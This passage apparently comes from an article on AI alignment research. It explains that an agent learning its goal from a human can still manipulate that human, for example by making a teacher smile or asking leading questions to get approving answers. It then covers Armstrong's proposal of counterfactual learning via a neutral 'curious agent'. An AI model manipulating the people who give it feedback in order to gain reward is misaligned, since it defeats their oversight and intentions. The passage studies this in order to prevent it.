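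A commenter on that explanation objected that even the stricter property does not protect people as one would hope. *Learning and manipulating learning* includes the commenter's example, in which the reward measures how much the person teaching the agent smiles. If the agent cannot change which goal it has, the learning process is unriggable, but the agent can still increase its reward by making the person smile. Likewise, an agent whose fixed goal is to hear "yes, that's what I wanted" cannot rig which goal it learns, but it has a strong incentive to ask its questions in whatever way gets that answer.

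Armstrong was more hopeful about another approach, which he called counterfactual learning. The designers specify a purely curious agent, which asks questions but has no stake in the answers. The real agent then pursues the goal the curious agent would have arrived at. In the folder example, this means judging a deletion by what the person would have said to a neutral question, even if the agent asked a leading one, so the agent gains nothing by asking it. Someone still has to decide which question is neutral, and Armstrong said that defining the curious agent was the challenge.
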